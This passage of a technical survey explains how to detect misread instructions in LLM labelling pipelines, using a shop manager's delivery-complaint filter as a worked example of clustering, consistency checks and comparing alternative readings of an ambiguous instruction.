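Without steering, the groups matched the topic or the programming language and had no relation to the other label. Steering worked very well for sentiment in the support messages. For the programming questions, only removing the dominant theme had much effect, and even then the score was low. The researchers gave the clustering program the correct number of groups, which a real user would not know.

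Steering towards one label nearly always made the groups worse for the other. If the manager steers towards "how late was the parcel?", she may get neat groups for one day, three days and a week, while the complaints about fees scatter among them. An open question such as "what is the customer unhappy about?" is safer, because it doesn't assume that the parcel was late. She also doesn't need to guess the answers. Listing the expected categories in the instruction raised the sentiment score from 0.73 to 0.95 but didn't improve results on the other two datasets.

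Instructions work only with embedding models trained to follow them. With SBERT, an older model without this training, an instruction left the sentiment score at zero, while rewriting the messages raised it to 0.58 or 0.46, depending on the type of rewrite. Rewriting requires one extra model call per message.

*Perspectives* (2026) presents an interactive document map that combines rewriting and instructions with a few labels from the user. *Focusing Condition* (2026) uses Amazon reviews to test embeddings for a stated condition, grouping the reviews by star rating in one test and by product category in another.

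### Groups formed by wording

Kahng and colleagues note that the language model calls in their clustering can produce errors, and that embeddings reflect the form of a sentence as well as its meaning. "The parcel arrived late" and "The parcel arrived broken" have almost the same form, so they may fall in the same cluster even though the manager wants only the first. "The order never came" could fall in a different cluster from other messages about missing parcels.

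*Behavior Latticing* (2026), which tries to infer people's motivations from their computer activity, gives an example of grouping by surface subject. HDBSCAN grouped observations that mentioned Fleet Week, a public event, and formed another group around travel logistics. Such groups describe what a person was dealing with but not why. In the delivery data, the equivalent would be a group for Christmas orders that mixes late parcels with high fees.

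Removing stock phrases may not prevent this. Fedorinina and colleagues removed common phrases about the limitations of language models, but several of their groups still centred on disclaimers such as "no personal experience". They report an average similarity of 0.91 within groups as a sign of high quality. Texts that repeat the same disclaimer would also score highly, so the figure does not show that each group shares a reason.

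The opposite problem arises when the same word has different meanings. In *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026), five separate runs of a model each proposed a criterion called "Clarity". The researchers grouped the criteria by the scores they gave to real feedback, not by name. Four of the five gave scores similar to those from criteria about actionability, and the fifth formed its own group. A manager who sees "poor service" in many rationales should look at the messages before assuming the phrase means the same thing each time.

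### Names that mislead

A model may give a sound group a misleading name. Chirkova and colleagues found that a model had merged two of the human annotator's groups for pizza orders, "Wrong topping" and "Wrong variables", under the name "Entity Mislabeling". In the delivery example, a model might merge the 130 complaints about fees with the 60 about couriers and call the result "Delivery fees". Or it might name the group of complaints about damaged goods "Delivery not completed properly", which the manager could easily take to mean missing parcels.

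The model that names the clusters may also use the same interpretation that caused the problem. In one of Chirkova and colleagues' examples, the generated answer and the reference answer followed different valid interpretations of an ambiguous question, but GPT-4o reported only that the generated answer lacked a required term. Similarly, a model that treats every delivery complaint as relevant is unlikely to name a group "outside the manager's definition".

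*Self-Supervised Skill Optimization* (2026) represents each group by one of its original descriptions instead of a new name, so the naming step cannot change the meaning. This works well if the chosen description is typical of the group, but a single description may be too specific for a varied group.

Gajcin and colleagues instead generate several possible names and check how many members of the group imply each one. They keep the best name and merge only the members that support it. When they removed this check for one of the models, the rules' agreement with that model's verdicts fell from 99% to 0% on one dataset and from 88% to 5% on another. The check therefore seems to prevent occasional large drops in agreement, though in a few other cases agreement was higher without it.

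Examples are the manager's main protection, and they should be chosen at random from the group. If she reads five random messages from the merged group of 190, the chance that none of them concerns a courier is about (130/190)⁵, or 15%. With ten messages it falls to about 2%. If the program shows only the messages closest to the centre of the group, they may all be about fees, however many she reads.

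### Wanted messages that never appear

The four groups leave out the 40 wanted complaints that the filter missed, so the manager could sort all 1,200 flagged messages perfectly and still have an incomplete count. hamel.dev's *How to Process Documents at Scale with LLMs* (2025) describes a pipeline in which a filter reduces 10,000 documents to 138, and later steps process only those. This saves money, but no later grouping or summary can recover a relevant document that the filter rejected.

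The manager can also cluster the rationales for the 8,800 unflagged messages. The 40 messages she wants are less than 0.5% of these, and they would fall below a minimum cluster size of 50 even if their rationales were all alike. Most of the rationales probably give the same reason, that the message does not mention delivery, and she can set those aside with a simple search. If 500 rationales remain, including those for all 40 messages, the 40 make up 8% of the set and are much more likely to form a visible group.

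But this search, like a keyword search of the messages, can miss "my order never came" if the model's rationale is that the customer did not mention delivery.

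## Checking outputs for anomalies and contradictions

The shop manager's clusters depend on the model's rationales. She can also check the labels directly, often with simple arithmetic on all 10,000 rows. She can test whether the totals are plausible, compare a record with similar ones, or look for answers that contradict each other.

### The share of positive labels

The simplest check is to compare the share of records the model flagged with a range the user considers plausible. The manager could base the range on last year's report, or label 400 random messages herself. If 32 of them belong in her report, the share is 8% with a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so the true share is probably between 5% and 11%. The filter flagged 12%, which is above this range. She should set the range before she sees the result, as Fang and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how closely a model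 must agree with human labels.

False positives matter most when the target is rare, such as rule-breaking content on Pinterest. In simulations, *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) found that missed records matter more when the target is common, so an unexpectedly low share of records labeled as the target deserves as much attention as an unexpectedly high one.

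*Not in My Backyard* (2025), which uses language models to study attitudes to homelessness, reports agreement scores and also the gap between the share of items the model gives a label and the share humans give it. It reports the gap because agreement scores can hide a model's overuse of a label.

In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) discovered that many of their labels were wrong after several themes appeared more often than expected. They had used GPT-4o to label 3,149 emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation discussed whether software projects had succeeded in a trial period. GPT-4o had done well in testing, with an F1 of 0.74 to 1.00 on the six themes. One of the researchers then read 60 of the positive labels for each theme. The shares below come from a later random sample of 150 emails.

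| Theme | Share by human labels | Share by GPT-4o | Positive labels that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community vitality | 21% | 25% | 12% |
| Corporate involvement | 9% | 9% | 8% |
| Cultural alignment | 11% | 16% | 27% |
| Mentor engagement | 4% | 5% | 53% |
| Policy compliance | 29% | 33% | 20% |
| Technical and market | 5% | 4% | 47% |

The size of the gap does not reliably indicate the number of errors. Nearly half of the positive labels for the "technical and market" theme were wrong, but its share was almost right because the model also missed emails it should have flagged. The shares for rare themes are also imprecise, since one email changes a share by 0.7 points.

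Most of the model's errors on that theme and on mentor engagement went against the written definition. For other themes, the model often flagged emails in which people debated a criterion instead of using it to judge a project. The original codebook was unclear about such emails, so the researchers tightened the rule and corrected some of their own labels.

### Repeated and missing values

Another check counts how often each value appears in a column. It would have exposed the $34 million contract values at Veterans Affairs, and would also catch a yes-or-no column that contains only "yes". A frequent value may still be correct, since one courier may deliver most of the shop's parcels.

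The most common wrong value can depend on the model and the prompt. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) tested models on detecting money laundering and naming its type. When models wrongly flagged legitimate cases, their answers often clustered on particular types, which differed between models and prompts. The paper treats these clusters as patterns to inspect and doesn't claim to explain them.

Missing answers should be counted separately. In the same study, Qwen3.5-27B gave no response in 38.7% of cases in one test, mostly because of a limit on how much text it could process. A yes-or-no column can hide such failures. Tran-Truong, Kieu and colleagues (2027) note in *SemReuse* that LOTUS records "true" when it cannot interpret a reply, whereas Oracle's function records FALSE for anything other than "yes". The same failure can therefore raise the number of true values in LOTUS and lower it in Oracle.

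### Changes between versions of the instruction

When the manager edits her instruction, she can run both versions on the same messages and count how many labels changed in each direction. Suppose she adds "do not count complaints about fees", and the number of flagged messages falls from 1,200 to 1,070. That drop of 130 matches the number of fee complaints in her clusters, so the edit seems to have worked.

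| | New version: yes | New version: no |
|---|---|---|
| Old version: yes | 1,035 | 165 |
| Old version: no | 35 | 8,765 |

But 200 labels changed. Even if all 130 fee complaints are now "no", 35 other messages lost their flag and 35 gained one. She should read these 70 messages, because the new sentence may have changed how the model labels other kinds of messages.

A few changes may be noise. When Tran-Truong and colleagues ran LOTUS twice with the same filters, 99.97% of the labels matched, which would mean about three changes in 10,000 messages. The manager can measure the noise by running the old version twice. She should also edit one rule at a time, as *When F1 Is Not Enough* does with codebook entries, so she can tell which edit caused a change.

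If the outputs don't change, the two versions may still differ in meaning. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) describes a database query that lacked an instruction to remove duplicates but still returned the right result, because the test data happened to contain none. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) allows for this by testing pairs of definitions both on data where they give the same answer and on data where they don't. If no customer complained about fees in May, the manager can't use the May messages to tell whether her new sentence works.

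### Records that differ from their neighbours

Checks on single records look for labels that differ from those of similar messages. The program embeds the messages and finds the k most similar to each one. One possible score is

s(i) = Σ sim(i, j) × [yⱼ ≠ yᵢ] / Σ sim(i, j)

where both sums run over the neighbours j of message i, sim is the cosine similarity, and the bracket is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match. The score is 0 when every neighbour has the same label as the message and 1 when none does.

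Suppose the filter gave "My order never came" a "no", and its five nearest neighbours are as follows.

| Neighbour | Similarity | Label |
|---|---|---|
| My parcel never arrived | 0.92 | Yes |
| The order hasn't turned up | 0.90 | Yes |
| Still waiting for my order | 0.85 | Yes |
| I never placed this order | 0.78 | No |
| My order was never confirmed | 0.75 | No |

The similarities add up to 4.20, of which the three neighbours with a different label contribute 2.67. The score is 2.67 / 4.20, or 0.64, which would put the message near the top of a list for review. So the check can find some of the 40 complaints the filter missed, including ones that a search for "parcel" would not find.

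It can also raise false alarms, because embeddings may place messages with similar wording close together even when they need different labels.

If the pipeline produces text, a program can measure each output's average distance from its nearest neighbours and list the most isolated outputs, but these may be the correct ones. For example, if the model listed physical symptoms as the "discomfort level" of most patients, an output such as "seemed nervous about asking questions" would stand out, even though it is the kind of answer the analyst wanted.

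Model errors in mathematics also tend to resemble one another. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) computed embeddings of passages containing mistakes and found that those written by language models formed denser and more clearly separated clusters than those written by people. If labelling errors cluster in the same way, searching for isolated records will miss many of them.

Some methods try to predict errors more directly. *Ensembling LLM-Induced Decision Trees for Explainable and Robust Error Detection* (2025) has a language model write decision trees that detect errors in a table, then combines their outputs without labelled data. Its average F1 score was 16.1% higher than the strongest earlier method's. *Relational Deep Dive* (2025) trains a classifier on a model's internal activity to predict whether each extracted value is wrong. This requires access to the model's internals and examples that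 people have labelled right or wrong, so the classifier can only learn the interpretation those people used.

### Disagreement between models

A pipeline can run a second model on each record and compare the outputs. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) scores disagreement from 0, when all models choose the same label, to 1, when they all choose different ones. It averages the scores for each label so experts can start with the labels that have the most disagreement. According to the paper, the score does not show whether any label is wrong.

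Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, explains why disagreement is more informative than agreement. If two yes-or-no filters disagree on 300 of 10,000 messages, exactly one of them is wrong on each of those 300, so at least one filter has made 150 or more errors. But if they agree on every message, they could both be right every time or wrong every time.

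High overall agreement can also hide large differences in what the models flag. Tran-Truong and colleagues found that any two of their models agreed on 92–97% of records but shared only 49–70% of their positive labels.

### Contradictions between instructions

Logical checks compare the answers to two related instructions. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a model that accepts that a material is iron but denies that it is metal. Since all iron is metal, the two answers cannot both be right. If condition p implies condition q, every record that passes p should also pass q, and the violation rate is

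v = (records that pass p but fail q) / (records that pass p)

The calculation needs no labelled data. The manager could run a second filter for messages that "complain that a parcel is late or missing", which should all count as complaints about delivery. Suppose it flags 790 messages, including 36 that her original filter rejected. The violation rate is 36 / 790, or 4.6%. She could read those 36 messages to find most of the 40 complaints that the original filter missed.

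Tran-Truong and colleagues measured such violations while trying to make filters cheaper. Their system, SemReuse, published in October 2026, saves the results of earlier filters so that a search for documents about baseball can skip those that a filter for sports has already rejected. This is safe only if the model would also reject those documents when filtering for baseball.

To test this, the researchers wrote 47 filters about topic, style and sentiment, and declared 24 implications between them before running any model. They then ran the filters on 2,000 documents. With Llama-3.1-8B, the only implication that held exactly was between two identically worded filters. For the median implication, the broader filter rejected 9.3% of the records that passed the narrower one.

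| Model | Implications that held exactly, of 24 | Missed at most 10% of records | Median share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 12 | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 | 13 | 4.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 4 | 15 | 5.5% |

Random variation is unlikely to explain the violations, because each model gave the same answers when the researchers repeated 200 calls. Small samples can make an implication look more reliable than it is. On only 500 documents, five implications held exactly for Llama and 12 for Mistral.

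Correcting the violations removed most of the savings. When SemReuse applied the implications without checking them, it roughly halved the number of model calls but found only 69% of the records that Llama would have selected in a full run. When it checked and repaired the results, it saved only about 6% of the calls.

### What a violation reveals about intent

If the implication holds, a violation shows that at least one of the two answers is wrong. It does not show which one, or whether the user would accept the implication. The researchers declared that a document about medicine is also about science, but Llama broke this rule for 34% of the medical documents, and Qwen and Mistral for 62% to 66%. Someone asking about a drug's side effects is writing about medicine, but many readers wouldn't call the message scientific. The models may have read "science" more narrowly than the researchers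 did.

If the user wants all medical documents to count as science, that would be a mismatch, and the check would reveal it without any labels. But if the user means only research, the declared implication would be wrong and the model's answers might be fine. Either way, the user learns that they need to define "science".

The 9.3% figure measures how consistent the model's answers are with one another, not how often they depart from what a user wants, because Tran-Truong and colleagues treated the model's own answers as the reference. They tested fairly small models, with 8 to 27 billion parameters, and did not test the strongest commercial ones.

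Logical consistency does not prove that an answer is right. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) found that GPT-4o was more consistent than the other models tested, even on examples where its overall answer was wrong.

Other relationships allow similar tests. If message A contradicts message B, then B also contradicts A. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) found, however, that about one in ten contradictions that models identified did not hold in both directions. A pipeline looking for duplicate complaints could run the same test by swapping the two messages.

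### Comparing a label with the answers behind it

A user can also split an instruction into smaller questions, calculate the label from the answers, and compare it with the label the model gives directly. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 626 assessments of clinical trials. Models answered 22 detailed questions about how each trial was run. Published rules convert the answers into a risk rating for each of five areas, and the models also rated each area directly.

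| Model | Direct rating matched the one implied by its answers |
|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 78.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.6% |

These models followed simple rules well, correctly answering or skipping follow-up questions based on their earlier answers 97–99% of the time. They were much less consistent when a rating depended on several answers. In the hardest area, their ratings matched their answers only 48–58% of the time. Using the published rules to calculate the rating raised accuracy by 2% to 24% across the tested models.

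The manager's rule is much simpler, so her model may do better. She could ask it whether each message complains of a late parcel, a missing parcel, a fee, a driver or damage, then work out the label from the answers about late and missing parcels. If the model answers "yes" only for a fee but also gives the message a "yes" label when asked for one directly, she has found the misreading.

### Assertions and integrity constraints

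Programmers often write such checks into the pipeline as *assertions*, conditions that every output must satisfy. *Semantic Integrity Constraints* (Lee, Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding them to database queries. In the paper's example, a query searches hospital records for patients who probably have sepsis. Dates of birth must match a set format, extracted test results must appear word for word in the record, and summaries must stay under 1,000 characters. If a row fails, the system can try again and then keep the row, drop it or stop the query. Dropping rows may bias the totals, because the rows that fail are probably not typical.

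Ordinary code can check a date format or an exact quotation without error. Other constraints need a model's judgement, such as whether a "medical history" really is medical or describes the patient's social life. These checks come closer to finding a mismatch, but the checking model receives the same instruction and may interpret it the same way as the model that produced the output. Lee and colleagues note that estimating the reliability of such a check often requires human labels. They present a design and do not measure false alarms.

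Programs can also suggest assertions. In *PROMPTEVALS*, Vir, Shankar and colleagues (2025) collected 2,087 prompts from developers and used GPT-4o to derive 12,623 criteria from them. GPT-4o's first lists omitted an average of 1.35 criteria per prompt, so the researchers added a second pass to look for missing ones. But a criterion derived from a prompt can be ambiguous in the same way as the prompt. A model given "flag complaints about delivery" might derive the rule that every flagged message must concern delivery. A complaint about a delivery fee would then pass the check, even if the user didn't mean to include fees.

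*SPADE* (2024) instead derives assertions from the edits a developer makes between versions of a prompt. If the manager adds a sentence excluding fees, the program can turn that edit into a check. Such checks preserve what she has already learned, but they cannot reveal an exclusion she hasn't thought of.

### False alarms

Models that check outputs often reject correct ones, and how often depends heavily on what they are asked to check. When models reviewed software requirements in *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), the median false-alarm rate was 67% for conformance to the expected form, 9% for completeness and 0% for correctness. In *The Stochastic Shift*, a checker tried to come up with data on which a database query would fail, and it rejected about 32% of correct queries.

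The choice of model may matter too. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) gave several models 15 correct queries. DeepSeek-R1 70B flagged 47% of them as defective, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 33%, o1-preview 7% and o3-mini none. With so few queries, the differences were not statistically significant, and all four models are old.

Even a low false-alarm rate can create a lot of work. Suppose a checker reviews the 8,800 messages that the manager's filter did not flag, finds all 40 missed complaints, and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It raises 438 false alarms, so only about 8% of its 478 alarms are real.

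Consistency checks can produce false alarms and still miss most errors. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for finding conflicts between software documentation and tests by asking a model about a statement and its opposite. On 9,482 pairs, 72% of the method's alarms were correct, but it found only 48% of the conflicts.

A checker can do better when it is told which mistakes to look for. After their audit, Dunivin and colleagues gave GPT-4o a description of the common errors and asked it to review the positive labels for four themes. Between 79% and 100% of the labels it rejected were wrong, and it caught 58% to 84% of the wrong ones. For mentor engagement, F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.79. The people who wrote the description had found the errors by reading examples.

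### When the model misreads every similar record

Suppose the filter flags all 130 complaints about delivery fees. The nearest neighbours of "£6 to deliver one pair of socks is a joke" are probably other fee complaints, all labelled "yes", so its score is 0. A second model that also counts fees will give them all the same label. The rule that any message about a late parcel must also be flagged as a delivery complaint still holds, since flagging extra messages as delivery complaints doesn't violate it. All these checks detect inconsistency, and the filter has labelled the fee complaints consistently.

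The total may still be too high, but only if the misreading affects enough messages. With all 440 unwanted messages included, the filter flags 12% of messages, above the manager's range of 5% to 11%. If fees were the only problem, the filter would flag 760 + 130 = 890 messages, or 8.9%, and the total would pass the check.

A logical check can work if it includes part of the manager's own rule. She could specify that no message whose only complaint is about price should pass her filter, then run a second filter to find such messages. If it finds 120 and her original filter flagged 118 of them, the violation rate is 98%. She doesn't need labelled data, but she has to suspect that fees are a problem.

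She can use data from outside the messages to detect the misreading, even if she has not thought about fees, drivers or damaged boxes. Every flagged message should concern a parcel that arrived late or never arrived, so she can compare the labels with the courier's tracking records. If the records show that about 400 of the 1,200 flagged messages concern parcels that arrived on time, she will know that something is wrong. Some of the 400 may be correctly flagged, because a courier can mark a missing parcel as delivered, so she should read a sample before changing the instruction.

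## Comparing the results of alternative readings

The checks on the finished table missed the fee complaints because the filter had given them all the same label. To find such cases, the shop manager can have a model write out several readings of "flag complaints about delivery", apply each one to the same sample of messages, and look at the messages whose labels differ. She doesn't have to suspect fees in advance, as long as at least one reading labels fee complaints differently from the others.

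### The basic procedure

1. A model lists distinct readings of the instruction and writes each one as a complete instruction.
2. The pipeline applies every reading to the same sample of records.
3. The program finds the records on which the readings disagree and shows the user a few of them.
4. The user labels those records, and her labels indicate which reading she means.

Suppose the model proposes three readings. The narrow one covers only late or missing parcels, the middle one adds damaged goods, and the broad one covers any complaint about delivery, including its price and the driver.

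| Message | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| My order never came | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The box sat in the rain and the lamp is ruined | No | Yes | Yes |
| £6 to deliver one pair of socks is a joke | No | No | Yes |
| Does this lamp come in blue? | No | No | No |

She only needs to decide about the ruined lamp and the socks. Of her 10,000 messages, 440 count under the broad reading but not the narrow one, so a random sample of 300 would include about 13 of them. With only 60 complaints about drivers in the collection, there is a 16% chance that the sample contains none. If she has already run the filter, she can instead sample 300 of the 1,200 flagged messages and expect about 110 that count only under the broad reading, but she won't see the messages that the filter rejected.

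People may not notice an ambiguity until they see a second reading. *PleaSQLarify* (2026) describes a tool that shows users several interpretations of a question about a database. Several participants said they had not realised the question was ambiguous until the tool showed them alternatives. One of them, while exploring a different ambiguity, noticed that "lasting two hours" could mean either exactly two hours or at least two hours.

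### Writing readings that really differ

When asked for "other possible meanings", a model may return paraphrases. To avoid this, *Probing Ambiguity* (2026) gives the model one interpretation and asks whether a valid but "genuinely different" one exists. The model can answer that there is none.

Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, set three conditions for a clarified version of a question. It must have only one answer, that answer must also be valid for the original question, and two versions with the same answer count as one. Similarly, each reading of a filter's instruction should settle the label for nearly every record, be a fair interpretation of the instruction, and change at least some labels.

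It may help to tell the model where to look for gaps. *PrepBench* (2026), a benchmark for preparing data with plain-language requests, lists several common ones. Terms such as "recent records" and "high-value customers" lack a threshold. Rules can also overlap. If fragile items cost $5 to ship and orders of $100 or more cost $3, the fee for a fragile $120 order is unclear. The manager's instruction is similarly unclear about a customer whose parcel came late but who says she doesn't mind.

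The requests should differ only in the reading they state, because other changes in wording could also cause the results to disagree. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) tested this in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, using models that translate questions into SQL, the standard database language. When the researchers kept the original request and added one clause stating the intended reading, the models wrote the right query for 80.7% of 363 readings. When a model rewrote the whole request instead, the figure fell by 8.5 or 10.5 percentage points, depending on the rewriting prompt. The rewrites usually kept the chosen reading but lost something else, such as a formula or an output column.

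*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) limits its lists to five interpretations, which covers most cases in existing datasets, and suggests that a clarifying question may work better when there are more.

### Why running the same instruction again is not enough

Rerunning the original instruction several times can reveal other readings only if the model sometimes applies them. If the model follows the broad reading 98% of the time, there is about a 90% chance (0.98⁵) that five runs on the message about socks will all return "yes". If the program always takes the most probable answer, rerunning it will never reveal the narrow reading.

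Xu and colleagues found this problem in recent models. One of their requests was for the "average rental price per day" of a group of films. If one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days, averaging the two daily prices gives $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average number of days gives $1.50. The researchers built 204 sets of three requests, in which one request was ambiguous in this way and the other two each specified one reading. They tested two models from OpenAI (GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol) and two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5), and told the models to state their assumptions and write queries for any other reading that the request supported.

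The models often gave only one reading. In sets where a model could answer both specific requests, it gave both readings for the open request in 15% to 58% of cases. When asked for only the reading they had missed, the models computed it in 72% to 94% of cases.

Resampling recovered few of the missing readings. For 55 of the sets, the researchers drew five queries from each model without asking for alternatives, and no model produced both readings for more than 14 sets. When asked for alternatives, Sonnet gave both readings in a single response for 34 sets. This is good evidence for requesting each reading explicitly and applying it in a separate call. It doesn't show how often ordinary instructions are ambiguous, because the researchers chose ambiguous requests. The ambiguities also concerned calculations, and results may differ for text labeling.

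### Separating ambiguity from other uncertainty

Disagreement between two readings of a record could also be random. *Entropy*, a measure of uncertainty, helps separate the two causes. For a label that is "yes" with probability p,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy is 0 bits when the label is certain and 1 bit when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. When the outputs are text, the program first groups those with the same meaning, so that "back pain" and "pain in the back" count as one answer. The entropy of these groups is called *semantic entropy*.

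Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, divide the total into two parts:

ambiguity = H(Y|x) − E_z[H(Y|x, z)]

where x is the record with its instruction, Y is the label and z is a reading. H(Y|x) is the total uncertainty when the readings are mixed together. E_z[H(Y|x, z)] is the average uncertainty that remains after fixing a reading. The difference is the part due to ambiguity.

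Consider two messages, with the narrow and broad readings equally likely.

| | "£6 to deliver one pair of socks is a joke" | "parcel tues again??" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes", narrow reading | 0 | 0.5 |
| Probability of "yes", broad reading | 1 | 0.5 |
| Probability of "yes", both combined | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total uncertainty | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average uncertainty within readings | 0 bits | 1 bit |
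| Ambiguity | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Both messages have the same total uncertainty, so the manager can't tell them apart by that figure alone. For the message about the socks, the model's answer is certain under each reading, but the two answers are opposite. The manager can settle this message, and the other fee complaints, by choosing a reading. That doesn't help with the garbled message, because the model's answer is equally uncertain under both readings. Someone has to read the message or find the customer's earlier emails.

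The result depends on the weights given to the readings. Equal weights count the narrow reading as much as the broad one, even if the model hardly ever uses it. If the weights instead match how often the model uses each reading, and it uses the broad one 98% of the time, the ambiguity of the message about socks falls from 1 bit to 0.14 bits.

The comparison also depends on running each reading more than once. With a single run per reading, the garbled message gets two different labels half the time, and the formula then gives 1 bit of ambiguity where there is none. Because a pipeline processes many similar records, it can also check for chance differences by comparing labels across those records. If 120 of 130 fee complaints change from "yes" to "no" under the narrow reading and none change the other way, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

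### How well the decomposition works

Hou and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5 on two sets of ambiguous and clear inputs. One set contains instructions, each paired with about 15 questions, and the other contains factual questions. The figures below are the chance that an ambiguous input scores higher than a clear one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Method | Instructions | Factual questions |
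|---|---|---|
| Asking the model how confident it is that the input is ambiguous | 57.9% | 55.0% |
| Semantic entropy of repeated answers | 66.0% | 54.9% |
| Decomposition with generated readings | 81.3% | 71.7% |
| Decomposition with the dataset's own readings | 96.7% | 89.8% |

The decomposition clearly beat resampling. Most of its remaining errors on the instructions disappeared when the researchers supplied the correct readings, so its main limit seems to be the quality of the list of readings. GPT-3.5 is a very old model. The researchers had also made the ambiguities in the instructions explicit, which probably made them easier to find than those in real instructions.

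In newer models, uncertainty within readings also helps predict accuracy. In *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models*, Ziletti and D'Ambrosi (2026) tested five models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 300 factual questions with readings written by people. Among the questions with the most varied answers overall, accuracy was 56.6% when answers varied little within each reading and 21.1% when they varied a lot. On a second set of 300 questions, the corresponding accuracies were 46.8% and 13.3%.

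The researchers work at the drug company Bayer, where a typical request is "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?" This could mean over 18 now or over 18 at diagnosis. The researchers recommend a different response to each combination of scores.

| | Answers stable within each reading | Answers vary within each reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings similar | Answer automatically | Have a person review the output |
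| Readings differ | Ask the user what she means | Ask the user and review the output |

In their clinical system, the queries that scored high on both measures made up 25% of the total and contained 51% of the errors.

Ziletti and D'Ambrosi replaced the simple subtraction with a more complicated calculation because they compute entropy from degrees of similarity between texts, and the subtraction gave impossible negative values in 37% to 60% of cases. A yes-or-no filter doesn't have this problem, because the entropy of a mixture of labels is never lower than the average entropy of its parts.

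### Readings that never reach the list

A low ambiguity score can mean that the instruction is clear or that the model produced only one reading. Tang and colleagues therefore distinguish *world ambiguity*, which covers every valid answer to a question, from *model ambiguity*, which covers only the valid answers that a given model can produce. For "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", a model with information about both the 1967 and 2016 films can give two answers, Sterling Holloway and Scarlett Johansson, while a model with information about only the 2016 film can give only Johansson.

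The CircleClar method estimates model ambiguity. The model lists all plausible answers to a question, and does this six times in total. For each answer, it writes a clarified question that should lead to that answer, then answers the clarified question ten times. The method keeps the original answer if it is the most common result and appears at least 60% of the time. This removes answers that the model proposed but cannot reproduce.

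Tang and colleagues tested four models on three datasets, and CircleClar recovered the models' answers best in seven of the 12 combinations. On 100 carefully checked questions, its average F1 with GPT-5.4-mini was 74.1%, compared with 63.9% for an adapted version of Hou and colleagues' 2023 method. With the stronger GPT-5.5, the adapted method scored higher, at 77.9% compared with 68.9% for CircleClar. CircleClar can only filter the answers the model first lists. With GPT-5.5, it found an average of 68% of the answers the model could give when someone supplied the right clarification.

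Xu and colleagues' results also suggest that generated lists are often incomplete. Their method first checks whether a request is ambiguous and then answers each reading in a separate call. On 90 ambiguous questions from an existing benchmark, it returned every reading for only 32 with Sonnet 5.5 and 37 with GPT-6 Sol. On 111 of their own open requests, it returned every reading for 78 with Sonnet 5.5 and 62 with GPT-6 Sol. Some of these failures were due to wrong queries rather than missing readings. A method that searched more widely covered 54 of the 90 benchmark questions with GPT-6 Sol, but on clear questions only 44% of its queries were correct, compared with 67% for the more selective method.

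A longer list of readings won't help if the user's meaning depends on information the model doesn't have. Suppose the shop's contract with its courier counts a parcel as late only after two working days, and the manager's report follows the contract. The model has no reason to propose that rule, and all three of its readings would flag a parcel that was one day late.

A model may also apply a listed reading badly. The tests with borrowed definitions showed that changing the definition in the prompt changes the labels, but it may not change enough of them. If the model still flags half the fee complaints under the narrow reading, the comparison will show only half the true disagreement.

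### Using several models

Another option is to give the original instruction to several models and treat disagreement among their answers as a sign of ambiguity. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) does this for general requests such as "Recommend some coffee shops". Five models answer each request, a program groups the answers by meaning, and the entropy of the groups measures the uncertainty. The system asks a clarifying question if the entropy, calculated with natural logarithms, passes 0.45. If four answers agree and one differs, the entropy is about 0.50, which is enough to trigger a question.

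Yang and colleagues compared this with repeated sampling from one model on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Requests that need clarification | Flagged by resampling one model | Flagged by five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClariLM-test | 61.9% | 53.9% | 77.8% |
| IN3 | 88.0% | 34.3% | 73.2% |
| CLAMBER | 50.0% | 31.0% | 61.1% |

Resampling one model flagged too few requests on every benchmark, which is consistent with a model tending to repeat the same reading. Comparing readings from five models flagged too many on two of the benchmarks. The table compares only overall rates, so it doesn't show whether either method flagged the right requests.

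Entropy alone was also unreliable. A separate model judged whether each request lacked information, and its judgments conflicted with the entropy in 28% to 52% of cases, depending on the dataset. Another model resolved the conflicts. The researchers then trained a small model on about 10,000 examples produced this way, so that it could decide by itself whether to ask for clarification. It was right 81.9% of the time on ClariLM-test and 65.2% on CLAMBER. On IN3 it was right 87.0% of the time, below the 88.0% that a model would get by always asking.

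Models can disagree for several reasons. One model may read the request differently, know less than the others, or have made a random slip, and a single answer from each can't separate these causes. For readers of rules, *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) makes the necessary distinction between how undecided each reader is and how far the readers disagree with one another. To measure both, the manager would have to run each model several times, and she would still miss any misreading that all her models share.

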